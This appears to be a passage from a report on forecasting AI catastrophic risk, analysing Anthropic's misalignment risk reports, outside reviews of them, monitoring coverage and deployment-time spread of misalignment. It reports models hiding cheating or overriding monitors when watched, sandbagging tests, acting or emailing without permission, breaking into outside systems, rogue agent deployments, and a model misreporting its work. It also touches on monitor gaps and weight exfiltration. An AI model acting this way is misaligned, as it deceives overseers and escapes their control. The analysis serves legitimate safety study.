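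An expert is well calibrated if, for example, their 90 percent ranges contain the truth 90 percent of the time. Multiplying overconfident estimates can make the final range far too narrow. If the ranges in the invoice example contained the truth only about 60 percent of the time, they would be half as wide as they should be on a logarithmic scale. The corrected range for the yearly loss would run from about $700 to $14 million instead of $8,000 to $1.2 million.

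Nobody has yet shown how well calibrated these experts are on AI risk, because the events they estimate are rare, recent or unprecedented. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer, a cybersecurity expert, by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasoning behind each one. He objected to all three. This shows he read the estimates critically and could spot a planted error, but not that the other nine estimates were right.

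The researchers also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. When they gave it scores on two benchmarks that test similar skills, its estimates of how much AI would help an attacker differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Its estimates also followed the same trend as those of one of two groups of human experts. These results are evidence that the estimates are consistent, but not that they are accurate. The two human groups can't both be a reliable standard if they disagree, and five characters played by one model may make the same errors. Jackson and colleagues also raise a concern about circularity, because developers would rely on language models to judge how dangerous language models are.

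Researchers can still check parts of a risk model. In an uplift study, they give some people access to an AI model and compare their success at a task with that of people without access. If experts predict that access will raise the success rate from 20 to 40 percent and it rises only to 22 percent, they have overestimated the AI model's effect on that step. Murray and colleagues want to register such predictions before the studies begin.

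They also make a prediction that companies could check against records of real attacks. One of their risk models implies a substantial rise in double-extortion ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI models solve nearly all of a benchmark called BountyBench. In these attacks, criminals both lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them. If the attacks didn't increase, that would count against the risk model, although better defences could also explain the result. Even if they did increase, AI might not be the cause, because criminals' tools and methods change for other reasons too.

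### Failures that nobody has listed

Probabilities must add up to 1 across all possible outcomes, so assigning them requires a complete list of outcomes, such as the six faces of a die. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts have no such list for advanced general-purpose AI, because some of the possible harms have not occurred to anyone. Drug regulators, by contrast, may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to detect it.

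Modellers can add a "leak" term to a Bayesian network to cover causes they have left out. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, which treats every unlisted path to harm as impossible. They also choose scenarios in a way that favours attacks that were common in the past, a bias they consider acceptable for a forecast of only the next year. Judging by several of the 2026 incidents, even a year can be too long. An analyst working from past cases that spring would have been unlikely to include hundreds of isolated agents organising an attack through an improvised message board.

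Workshop participants therefore suggested that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds. If the listed scenarios account for half of the true risk, the estimate is too low by a factor of two, and if they account for 1 percent, it is too low by a factor of 100. The share they account for can't be determined from the risk model itself. An estimate above the limit can justify delaying a release, but one below it can't justify going ahead, because the true risk may still be above the limit.

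Carpenter and colleagues answer that analysts can extend the list, even though they can't complete it. Their example is terrorism insurance. For a US government programme, insurers have had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive material over central Atlanta. No such attack has happened, but the scenario is detailed enough for an insurer to work out which of its customers would be affected.

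The proposal is to do the same for AI, repeatedly. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and cost. The organisers publish the story and an updated total, and the first team starts on another story. Keeping the groups apart is supposed to prevent a vivid story from leading to an inflated probability estimate, since the underwriters have no stake in making the story convincing.

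Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what someone misses by considering only events that have already happened. Suppose underwriters expect an imagined catastrophe once in 50 years, at a cost of $10 billion, or an average of $200 million a year. If an analyst who doesn't use the process has a 30 percent chance of thinking of this catastrophe, her estimate will be too low by an average of $140 million a year, which is 70 percent of the expected loss.

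This calculation measures her error against the underwriters' estimate, so it largely assumes that the estimate is right. The researchers allow for random mistakes by the underwriters, and separately consider the case in which they exaggerate a frightening scenario. But underwriters have no past AI catastrophes from which to learn how far off they tend to be. Carpenter and colleagues also concede that the total omits risks nobody has imagined, and that writing a long list could make people overconfident about the risks they haven't listed. They think the best way to find out whether the process is useful is to try it.

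Wisakanto and colleagues try to extend the list more systematically. They go through a model's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect, rather than starting with familiar attacks. They ask how each could lead to harm, whether the model is competent or not. This might reveal a danger that has no precedent, but only if someone recognises it when they come to it.

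Explicit numbers can also show where people disagree, even without a complete list. Suppose two assessors both put the yearly chance of some attack at 1 in 1,000. One thinks there is a 10 percent chance that anyone will try and a 1 percent chance that an attempt will succeed. The other thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attempt but that it would certainly succeed. If both had just called the risk low, nobody would have noticed that they disagreed about whether the defences work. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction of a tenfold rise in damage is much easier to refute than a prediction of a "significant" rise.

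This is a good reason to write the numbers down, but doing so doesn't add the scenarios the risk model leaves out. Those omissions can distort even comparisons between safeguards. If a model includes only the two most common attacks, a filter that blocks both may look better than monitoring, yet do nothing if attackers switch to a third.

### What the EU Code requires

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to risk modelling despite these problems. The Code describes how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its rules on severe, large-scale risks apply to the most advanced models and cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

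Measure 3.3 requires signatories to model each of these risks using methods that are at least "state of the art" and to build on scenarios they have already developed. The next measure requires them to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be numerical, such as a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, or verbal, such as "moderate" or "critical".

The Code doesn't define the state of the art, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what it is. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Code also lacks specific guidance on how to present an estimate without hiding its uncertainty or the different ways harm could occur. One company could therefore submit a simulation with 90 percent ranges and another a one-word estimate, and a regulator would have no reliable way to tell which company's model was more dangerous.

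## Developers' arguments that misalignment risk is low

The EU's Code lets developers describe a risk in words, such as "low". Anthropic does this for misalignment, because no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions, and so there are no past cases for estimating a frequency. It publishes a written argument that its models are unlikely to cause such a catastrophe, and summarizes the argument in a risk rating. In August 2026, Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low".

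### Safety cases and risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim such as "this agent can change our code without a person's approval" and divides it into smaller claims until each one is supported directly by evidence. One smaller claim might be that the agent lacks the skill to hide a harmful change, and another that reviewers would find such a change. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to write safety cases before regulators let the facilities run.

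Safety engineers have also seen such arguments fail. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. They missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. A developer that cites its good experience with earlier models could make the same mistake.

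A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the catastrophic risk from its current models. An operator writes a safety case to show that a system is safe enough, whereas a developer writing a risk report could in principle find that the risk is too high. Anthropic's reports combine the two, since they estimate the risk but consist largely of arguments that it is small.

Anthropic started writing arguments that misalignment risk is low because it was losing confidence in its tests of whether a model had reached a capability threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, required a case about misalignment once a model could automate enough AI research. According to the policy's published history (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach that threshold, but ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. The company had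 therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Since February 2026, the policy has called for regular Risk Reports on all deployed models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has published four main ratings of this risk.

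| Date | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | Low |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made the first such argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which they wrote as practice for later obligations. They assessed the risk that a model's misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) was "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. Part of the argument was that the model was unreliable at very complex tasks, particularly those that required it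 to work alone for more than tens of minutes.

NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that the February rating was almost the same, although Opus 4.6 had occasionally sent unauthorised emails to complete a task.

By April the argument from incompetence had weakened. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. The company considered it the best-aligned model it had released, but rated its risk higher than its predecessors' because people gave it more freedom and its rare failures could do more damage. Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged these errors tolerable for Mythos Preview but warned that the same standard of rigour would not be enough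 for more capable models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had no current plans to release Model 2. Anthropic rated misalignment risk "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less sure of its arguments, though it believed they probably still supported "very low".

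The 2025 premise about what models could not do held for less than a year. Any forecast based on such a premise no longer holds once a later model gains the missing capability.

### What the words commit Anthropic to

The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". Readers can accept the "very low" rating whether they take it to mean 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The move to "low" could mean that the estimated risk doubled or that it rose a hundredfold.

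Anthropic's policy page describes Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but the misalignment rating is at most a ranking. The April update contains one relevant number. Its threat model prioritizes actions that would greatly raise the likelihood of later harm from AI, and a footnote gives the example of a 50 percent proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. If that likelihood were 2 percent, such an action would raise it to 3 percent. The number describes how much damage an action must do to count, not how likely a model is to take one.

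The lack of numbers also makes it hard to add risks together. One of the August claims is that the risk from deliberately planted misalignment is "low". If "low" means the same thing throughout, the total risk can't be "very low", because a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts. thezvi makes this objection to Anthropic's view that "very low" was still defensible. Anthropic might be using "low" more loosely in the claim than in the final rating, but readers can't check this.

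A wide numerical range, like a verbal rating, avoids the false precision of a figure such as 0.37 percent. If a developer estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophic action at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 500, outsiders could at least compare that range with another developer's and with a legal limit.

Anthropic has already had to raise one of its risk ratings, from "very low" in February to "low", after discovering that its biological-weapons filters had not run on its contractor platforms. Nobody outside the company could have known in February that the original rating was wrong.

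### How the August argument divides the risk

Anthropic treats misalignment as a property of what a model computes, whether or not it appears in the output. A model that secretly planned sabotage while writing a harmless answer would therefore count as misaligned.

The argument then divides misalignment into three groups. Known misalignment is any kind Anthropic has reason to think exists, such as breaking rules to finish a task. Pervasive unknown misalignment would occur across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing ought to reveal it. Context-dependent unknown misalignment would occur only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For the two unknown groups, the argument covers only misalignment severe enough to contribute to one of eight listed routes to catastrophe.

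Anthropic multiplies three quantities for each group and adds the results:

Risk = P₁H₁U₁ + P₂H₂U₂ + P₃H₃U₃

P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The subscripts stand for known, unknown pervasive and unknown context-dependent misalignment.

thezvi points out that this is an accounting identity, true by definition, and is useful only if someone can estimate the quantities. Anthropic does so in words, through eight claims.

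| Claim | In brief | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models probably lack strong covert capabilities | Supports most of the other claims |
| 2 | Known misalignment does little expected harm | H₁ |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | P₂ |
| 4 | Unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment does little expected harm | P₃ × H₃ |
| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | U₁ and U₃ |
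| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from pervasive misalignment | U₂ |
| 7 | The eight routes cover enough of the danger | Risk outside the listed routes |
| 8 | Deliberately planted misalignment adds little risk | Risk that did not arise naturally |

Anthropic has observed misalignment in its models, so P₁ is high, and the first term can be small only if the harm is small or the safeguards work. The argument includes no estimate of H₂, the harm from pervasive misalignment, and Anthropic is only mildly confident that safeguards would help in that case. The argument that the second term is small therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

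### The premise about covert capabilities

A model has strong covert capabilities if it can deliberately undermine the methods its developer uses to check and restrain it. In its April update, Anthropic examined whether Mythos Preview could reason without writing its thoughts down, keep a secret, and act carefully and decisively when an opportunity arose. Similar evidence from August shows that the models do poorly when asked to leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions, or misbehave only at selected moments.

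A clean record in testing and monitoring is strong evidence against misalignment only if the model is bad at hiding it. Suppose an assessor initially puts the probability that a model is dangerously misaligned at 10 percent. If the model is bad at hiding misalignment, and testing and monitoring would reveal it 90 percent of the time, a clean record lowers that probability to about 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9)). If the model is good at hiding it, and testing and monitoring would reveal it only 10 percent of the time, the same record lowers the probability only to about 9 percent.

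The premise affects the share of harm that safeguards miss in the same way. Using round numbers, suppose that if Claim 1 is true, the chance of dangerous misalignment is 1 percent and safeguards fail to stop 10 percent of the resulting harm. The product is 0.1 percent. If Claim 1 is false, the chance is 10 percent and the safeguards miss 90 percent, which gives 9 percent. An assessor who is 95 percent sure of Claim 1 should combine the two:

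0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 9% ≈ 0.55%

The total is more than five times the estimate that assumes Claim 1 is true, and over 80 percent of it comes from the unlikely case in which the claim is false. If the developer eliminated all the risk in the case where the claim is true, the total would fall only to 0.45 percent, compared with about 0.19 percent if the developer instead became 99 percent sure of the claim.

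As thezvi notes, Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that many other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities. It doesn't estimate how likely that is, so readers can't do the calculation with the company's own numbers.

The tests behind the claim also have a weakness, in that a model that was good at concealment might conceal that skill too. Tests of other abilities share this problem to a lesser degree. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's concern that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe and might deliberately underperform. A poor score on a concealment test therefore shows a lack of ability only if the model was trying. thezvi still thinks the claim is probably true for now, partly because of evidence from inside the models, but expects it to become less true.

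METR (2025) raised a different problem in its review of the pilot report. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was low, but thought the model could in theory be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not make obvious. Such a model would not need to be good at deception, because this reasoning never appears in the text that monitors read. The clean record could therefore be misleading even if Claim 1, which concerns deliberate evasion, is true. METR considered this possibility unlikely, citing experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities, and lowered its confidence only slightly. The argument from limited capabilities is weaker for Mythos 5.

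### Four arguments for "very unlikely"

Anthropic reaches the "very unlikely" of Claim 3 by combining four arguments, each with a weaker conclusion:

- Experience with earlier Claude models makes unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely".
- Experiments in which researchers tried to train misaligned models make it "somewhat unlikely".
- A review of how Anthropic trained these particular models makes it "somewhat unlikely".
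- The alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits for bad behaviour, makes it "unlikely".

Combining weak arguments is legitimate if they are reasonably independent. Suppose the odds of misalignment are initially 1 to 4, or 20 percent, and each argument divides them by three. After four arguments the odds are 1 to 324, or about 0.3 percent. But the first and last arguments rely on Claim 1, that misalignment would have shown itself, and the review of training partly relies on it too, so the arguments can fail together, as safeguards can. If Claim 1 were false and only one argument still reduced the odds, they would be 1 to 12, or nearly 8 percent.

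The argument from experience also weakens when a new model differs a lot from earlier ones. Anthropic gave it less weight than usual in April because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than between earlier releases. Anthropic wrote that the argument could also fail if a misaligned model did nothing suspicious for many months to avoid getting caught. It thought this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, because it would have expected to see less cautious models fail first.

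The experiments with deliberate misalignment that Anthropic cited in April had a similar limit. They used versions of Claude Sonnet 4, which the company said significantly reduced its confidence that the results applied to Mythos Preview. The August report adds an experiment on a more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that researchers trained to pursue reward wherever it could. The model still looked well behaved on tasks that contained no hint of a reward or a grader. It cheated significantly less when the researchers presented an impossible coding task as a test for cheating. When they told it they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done or to override its monitor.

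That result supports Anthropic in one respect, because the misbehaviour was easy to find and didn't spread to everything the model did. But the model adjusted its behaviour to what the examiners seemed to want, so they would have underestimated the problem if they had told it the purpose of the assessment.

METR (2026) assessed a report on Opus 4.6 whose first general claim was that Anthropic's current training practices were relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but called several of the subclaims weak. These judgments are consistent, because a reviewer can believe a conclusion for reasons other than the ones the author gives. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers another part of Anthropic's February report, gives separate grades for the rigour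 of each argument, the adequacy of the information and the reviewers' agreement with the claim.

Both the verdict and the grades for rigour matter to a forecaster, because a weak argument with a correct conclusion may still give the wrong answer when applied to the next model.

### Misalignment in rare contexts

Claim 4 covers misalignment that appears only in circumstances too rare for training and testing to catch. It is harder to support than Claim 3, and Anthropic is less confident in it. In April, Anthropic argued that such behaviour would probably be neither coherent nor strategic, and that it would be dangerous mainly if its triggers were also good opportunities to do harm. Anthropic expected that combination to be rare, but possible.

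The risk depends heavily on whether a model is more likely to misbehave when it could do serious damage. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 of 100,000 tasks and that 1 of 10,000 tasks gives it a chance to do serious damage. If the two are unrelated, it will misbehave when it could do serious damage in one of a billion tasks. If it misbehaves only when it has such a chance, this happens in 1 of 100,000 tasks, which is 10,000 times as often. Measuring only how often the model misbehaves would not distinguish the two cases.

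thezvi argues that the two are unlikely to be unrelated. The relevant context might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it has a lot to gain. He doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, and suggests that it might be more so. For a model that picks its moments, he is surely right. For one that has merely learned a bad habit from a few odd training examples, Anthropic's reasoning is more convincing, and the report offers no way to tell in advance which kind of model a developer has.

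### Whether monitoring would catch an attempt

For most harms from internal use, Claim 5 depends on a four-step argument: a misaligned model would probably have to try many times, Anthropic would monitor many of those attempts, its monitors would flag at least one, and staff would then stop the harm.

According to thezvi's condensed account of the report, one monitor built on Opus 4.6 reads model outputs for most internal users. A second, built on Opus 4.8, also reads the prompts, but covers only a quarter of the potentially consequential actions in the most common coding tools. A further stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but also discards most of the true alarms in two of the tested categories. Researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week.

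Suppose the monitors see a quarter of harmful attempts, flag 90 percent of those, and pass 45 percent of the flagged ones to a human reviewer. Each attempt then has about a 10 percent chance of reaching a reviewer, but over 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one does is 88 percent. The attempts may not be independent, however. Anthropic admits that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps in coverage, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. When asked to guess the system's most important weaknesses, Mythos 5 and Model 2 did not mention these. That is mildly reassuring if the models answered honestly, which is again Claim 1.

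A METR staff member who tried to defeat the monitoring found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Those known vulnerabilities were serious, so this result doesn't show that the system is sound.

Anthropic's record also bears on the third step. The company discovered that its models had broken into outside systems only when it reviewed old transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search missed a whole set of these incidents. They occurred in evaluations, where monitoring coverage was thinner than for ordinary internal use, so they are weak evidence about how well the main monitors work. They are stronger evidence that the company can be wrong about what its monitoring covers.

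The argument from repeated attempts applies only to harm that staff can reverse. A model that copied its own weights (the numbers that define it) to an outside computer would need to succeed only once. Anthropic argues separately that it would probably catch such an escape and limit the damage. thezvi finds this unconvincing, particularly for a model as capable as Model 2.

He also rejects Claim 6, that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment. If a model had been misaligned across a broad range of situations and nobody had noticed, the monitoring would already have failed, so it would be odd to rely on it for further protection. P₂ and U₂ in the formula are not independent estimates, because learning that the misalignment exists should raise the estimate of how much harm gets past the safeguards.

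### Dangers outside the list

Everything so far concerns eight routes to catastrophe. A model could do safety research badly on purpose, either a little everywhere or in carefully chosen places. It could plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of later models. It could escape to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. Finally, it could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. In April, Anthropic considered only the first six routes, because Mythos Preview was not available to the general public.

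Claim 7 is that this list of eight dangers is sufficient. thezvi considers it useful but insufficient. Anthropic wrote the list and then designed its defences around it, so success against these eight is weak evidence that the defences would stop a ninth. In his view, success would be strong evidence only if the eight were a "held out test set", meaning dangers that nobody had specifically prepared for. A fairer test would have outsiders write scenarios that the safety team hadn't prepared for, then count how many the existing safeguards stopped.

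The attack on Hugging Face illustrates his concern. The agents were trying to fool a scoring program, and much of the damage, including to OpenAI's own training, was a side effect. An assessor looking for a model that deliberately sabotaged safety research could have missed the attack. Anthropic's list still had some use, because the agents' unauthorised projects resembled one item on it, a rogue deployment inside the company.

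METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 came closer to forecasting that event. It found that a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a small group of agents running without permission, was plausible. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's "very low" rating of catastrophic risk from the month before, because a company can have many such failures while the risk of a catastrophe stays low. A rating of catastrophic risk is therefore almost no help in predicting how often the smaller failures will happen. METR's finding was more useful for that because it described an event that people could recognise when it happened.

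In Claim 8, Anthropic sets aside misalignment that someone creates on purpose, for instance by adding poisoned examples to the training data. It argues that this would be hard to do undetected and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. thezvi objects that someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose, such as favouring a product or leaking information, and accidentally cause much worse damage.

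### Public use as evidence

METR agreed that misalignment risk from Opus 4.6 was low, partly because the public had used the model for several weeks without a major incident. This evidence was sensible to include, but a forecast made before release could not have used it and would have had to rely more on the subclaims that METR considered weak.

Weeks of public use without a visible incident are strong evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have caused one in that time. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of dangerous misalignment at 10 percent before release. If a dangerous model had a 50 percent chance of causing a visible incident in those weeks, the absence of one would lower the reviewer's estimate to about 5 percent. If the model would wait for a better opportunity and had only a 2 percent chance of causing an incident, the estimate would stay at almost 10 percent.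 The absence of incidents is also poor evidence that a model has not sabotaged research, because sabotage might take years to come to light.

"No major incident" covers only incidents that someone had found. In January 2026, before METR reviewed Opus 4.6, an early version of the model gained access to a real organisation's system during a test. Anthropic discovered this only in August. The model was not in public use at the time of the test, so METR's statement was correct, but the model's record looked cleaner than it was.

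### Reviews of the August report

Outside reviewers of the August report had very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and its feedback did not change the conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes METR's verdict as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

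Reviewers in that position can judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence in the report, but not whether the report omits contrary evidence. A clean record that misled the company would mislead them too.

METR had much better access, including extensive non-public data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). That section concerns a different danger, that AI systems will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation, while Anthropic had concluded that they had not.

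This disagreement became public almost four months after the date the report covers, which limited its value as an early warning. The measurements also made early recognition harder. Axios quotes Anthropic as less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in capability.

Better access didn't make all the evidence public either. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the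 points where informed people might disagree.

### The assessment made before use

Most of these documents describe models already in use. Anthropic's August report appeared about a month after the date it covers, and by then the company's staff had been using Mythos 5 and Model 2. The closest thing to a forecast is a review that Anthropic now carries out before it lets its staff use a new model widely. thezvi welcomes the review but points out that it rests on little evidence. The review is much shorter than the later assessment, consists mostly of discussions among the people responsible, and draws largely or entirely on tests of earlier versions of the model.

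For Model 2, Anthropic added a precaution and began with limited use in parts of the company that had better controls. This resembles a pilot and could reveal frequent faults before the model is used more widely, but it can't provide the months of varied experience that the later arguments rely on. Most of the eight routes also begin during internal use, so the company has to make its first decision about each model when it has the least evidence.

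## Forecasting changes after release and models not yet built

A developer that approves a model is predicting how it will behave over months of use, and may want to reuse the same safety argument for the next model. The prediction becomes less reliable as the conditions it was based on change. Over a few months, the model may stay the same while its instructions, tools and users change. The next model will also have been trained differently. For a model several years away, nobody knows how developers will build it or what people will let it do.

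### The same model, months later

Anthropic's experience up to 2025 suggests that a model's behaviour changes little after release. In its pilot sabotage report, Anthropic (2025) found no major, safety-relevant differences between how its earlier models behaved in internal testing and in real use. Minor faults in use, such as reward hacking in code, had generally appeared in testing too. The evidence is weaker for rare or hidden faults, because Anthropic relied on partial monitoring and user reports.

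As a precaution, developers can give each assessment an expiry date. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider updating the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration raises the risk. But a scheduled review comes too late for a change that takes days. For example, OpenAI's agents set up a new message board on 8 July 2026 and were attacking Hugging Face by 11 July.

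### How misalignment could spread during use

A model could pass its tests honestly and still become dangerous later, according to Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*. The AI safety group considers this the most plausible near-term route to "consistent adversarial misalignment", in which a model works against its developer across many tasks. The argument has four premises:

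1. A mostly well-behaved model may adopt a harmful goal in rare situations that tests don't reproduce, such as an unusually ambitious task in the real world.
2. An ambitious long-term goal gives a copy of the model a reason to spread it, because success is more likely if other copies pursue the same goal.
3. Copies can influence one another, for example through shared code, the internet, or the instructions and memory files that other copies read.
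4. The developer doesn't notice and stop the spread in time.

A model that had hidden a dangerous goal since training would have to get past most of its developer's audits. In Redwood Research's scenario, the model has no such goal to hide during the audits, so the danger could arise in less capable models.

Even a little spreading between copies makes the starting rate a poor guide to how many will be affected. Suppose one copy in a million develops a harmful goal by itself, and each affected copy passes it on to 0.5 others on average. The total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 affected copies per million. If each passes it on to 0.9 others, the total is 10 per million. If each passes it on to more than one, the number keeps growing until someone intervenes or it runs out of copies to reach. Testing copies separately can at best measure the original rate of 1 in a million.

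Current models usually carry information from one conversation to the next only if software supplies it, so a change in one copy doesn't automatically affect the others. But Redwood Research argues that altering what the other copies read may be enough to affect them, and that a copy with access to the company's servers might tamper with the running model itself.

The essay's main example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a period often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. This supports the premise that odd traits can spread through public text, but not the premise that ambitious goals will make models spread them on purpose. Similarly, in the attack on Hugging Face, the message board spread a plan among hundreds of agents, but they were already inclined to cheat, and nobody has shown that the board gave them lasting new goals.

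Redwood Research thinks the full scenario is still quite unlikely, because current models are poor at long, secret plans. It largely accepts Anthropic's use of this argument for Claude Mythos Preview but expects it to stop working soon. It also considers two arguments that a company might use instead:

- **Earlier models never spread misalignment.** This is reasonable evidence if the next deployment resembles the previous ones, but less so if the new model is better at planning, hacking and concealment.
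- **The first attempts would come at bad moments, so staff would catch them.** Redwood Research answers that a copy without a good opportunity may not try, which would concentrate the attempts where they are most likely to succeed. It allows for an exception, which is that a copy that cares only about its current task can't wait for a better chance and may take more risks.

Of the company reports Redwood Research examined, only Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview explicitly discussed this danger, and that report's overall risk assessment did not mention it. Redwood Research wants companies to treat spread between copies as a separate route to catastrophe and to assess whether a model's motivations stay stable during use. It also recommends continual audits, safeguards aimed at this kind of spread, and training that gives models a more stable character. The argument gives no probability,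 so it can't be used to correct a failure rate, but it points to an assumption that a report on a fixed model can easily leave out.

### Extending a conclusion to the next model

Developers could save a lot of work if one safety argument covered several models. Anthropic tried this in its pilot report, extending its conclusion about Claude Opus 4 to later models within a stated scope. It listed circumstances that would call the coverage into doubt unless further investigation resolved them, including:

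- a gain in reasoning-related abilities equal to at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace, measured from Opus 4;
- at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by reward) as the previous covered model, or an equivalent jump in earlier training;
- less than half of Opus 4's failure rate on any test of the ability to sabotage work undetected;
- an experiment showing that a model no more capable than Opus 4 could get past all the audits and still cause serious harm;
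- use in a setting where sabotage is possible and fewer than 25 technical staff have a meaningful view of the model's behaviour.

Anthropic also required at least a partial repeat of the alignment audit for nearly every new model, because small amounts of extra training can significantly change a model's behaviour. The old argument therefore reduces the testing a new model needs but doesn't eliminate it.

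In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk would be low for other models within the risk report's scope and found the reasoning sufficient. It also agreed that Opus 4.1 was within that scope, partly based on information that Anthropic removed from the public version. However, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown, which help determine whether a model is covered.

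The report's scope included Opus 4.1, which was only a moderate improvement. Anthropic excluded Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it was more capable and showed more evaluation awareness, and Claude Haiku 4.5 because of its evaluation awareness. Both were already public when Anthropic finished the report on 26 October 2025, so the conclusion did not cover two of its newest models even before anyone outside the company could read it. The much more capable Mythos Preview would almost certainly have fallen outside the scope too.

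Anthropic could tell from the scope when to stop relying on the old argument, so in that respect it worked. But its limits could miss gradual change. The fivefold limit applies to the increase over the last model covered, so three successive fourfold increases would all pass, despite a total increase of 64-fold. The limit on reasoning ability closes much of this gap because it is always relative to Opus 4.

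An important ability could also appear within a single permitted step. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which models fully acquired in-context learning (learning a task from examples in the prompt) over a fivefold increase in computing power.

A successor can also behave worse than the model before it. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company cancelled the release because the new model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and sometimes went ahead without the user's permission. OpenAI found these problems by testing the new model, and a forecast based on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour would have missed them.

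### Arguing for safety before training continues

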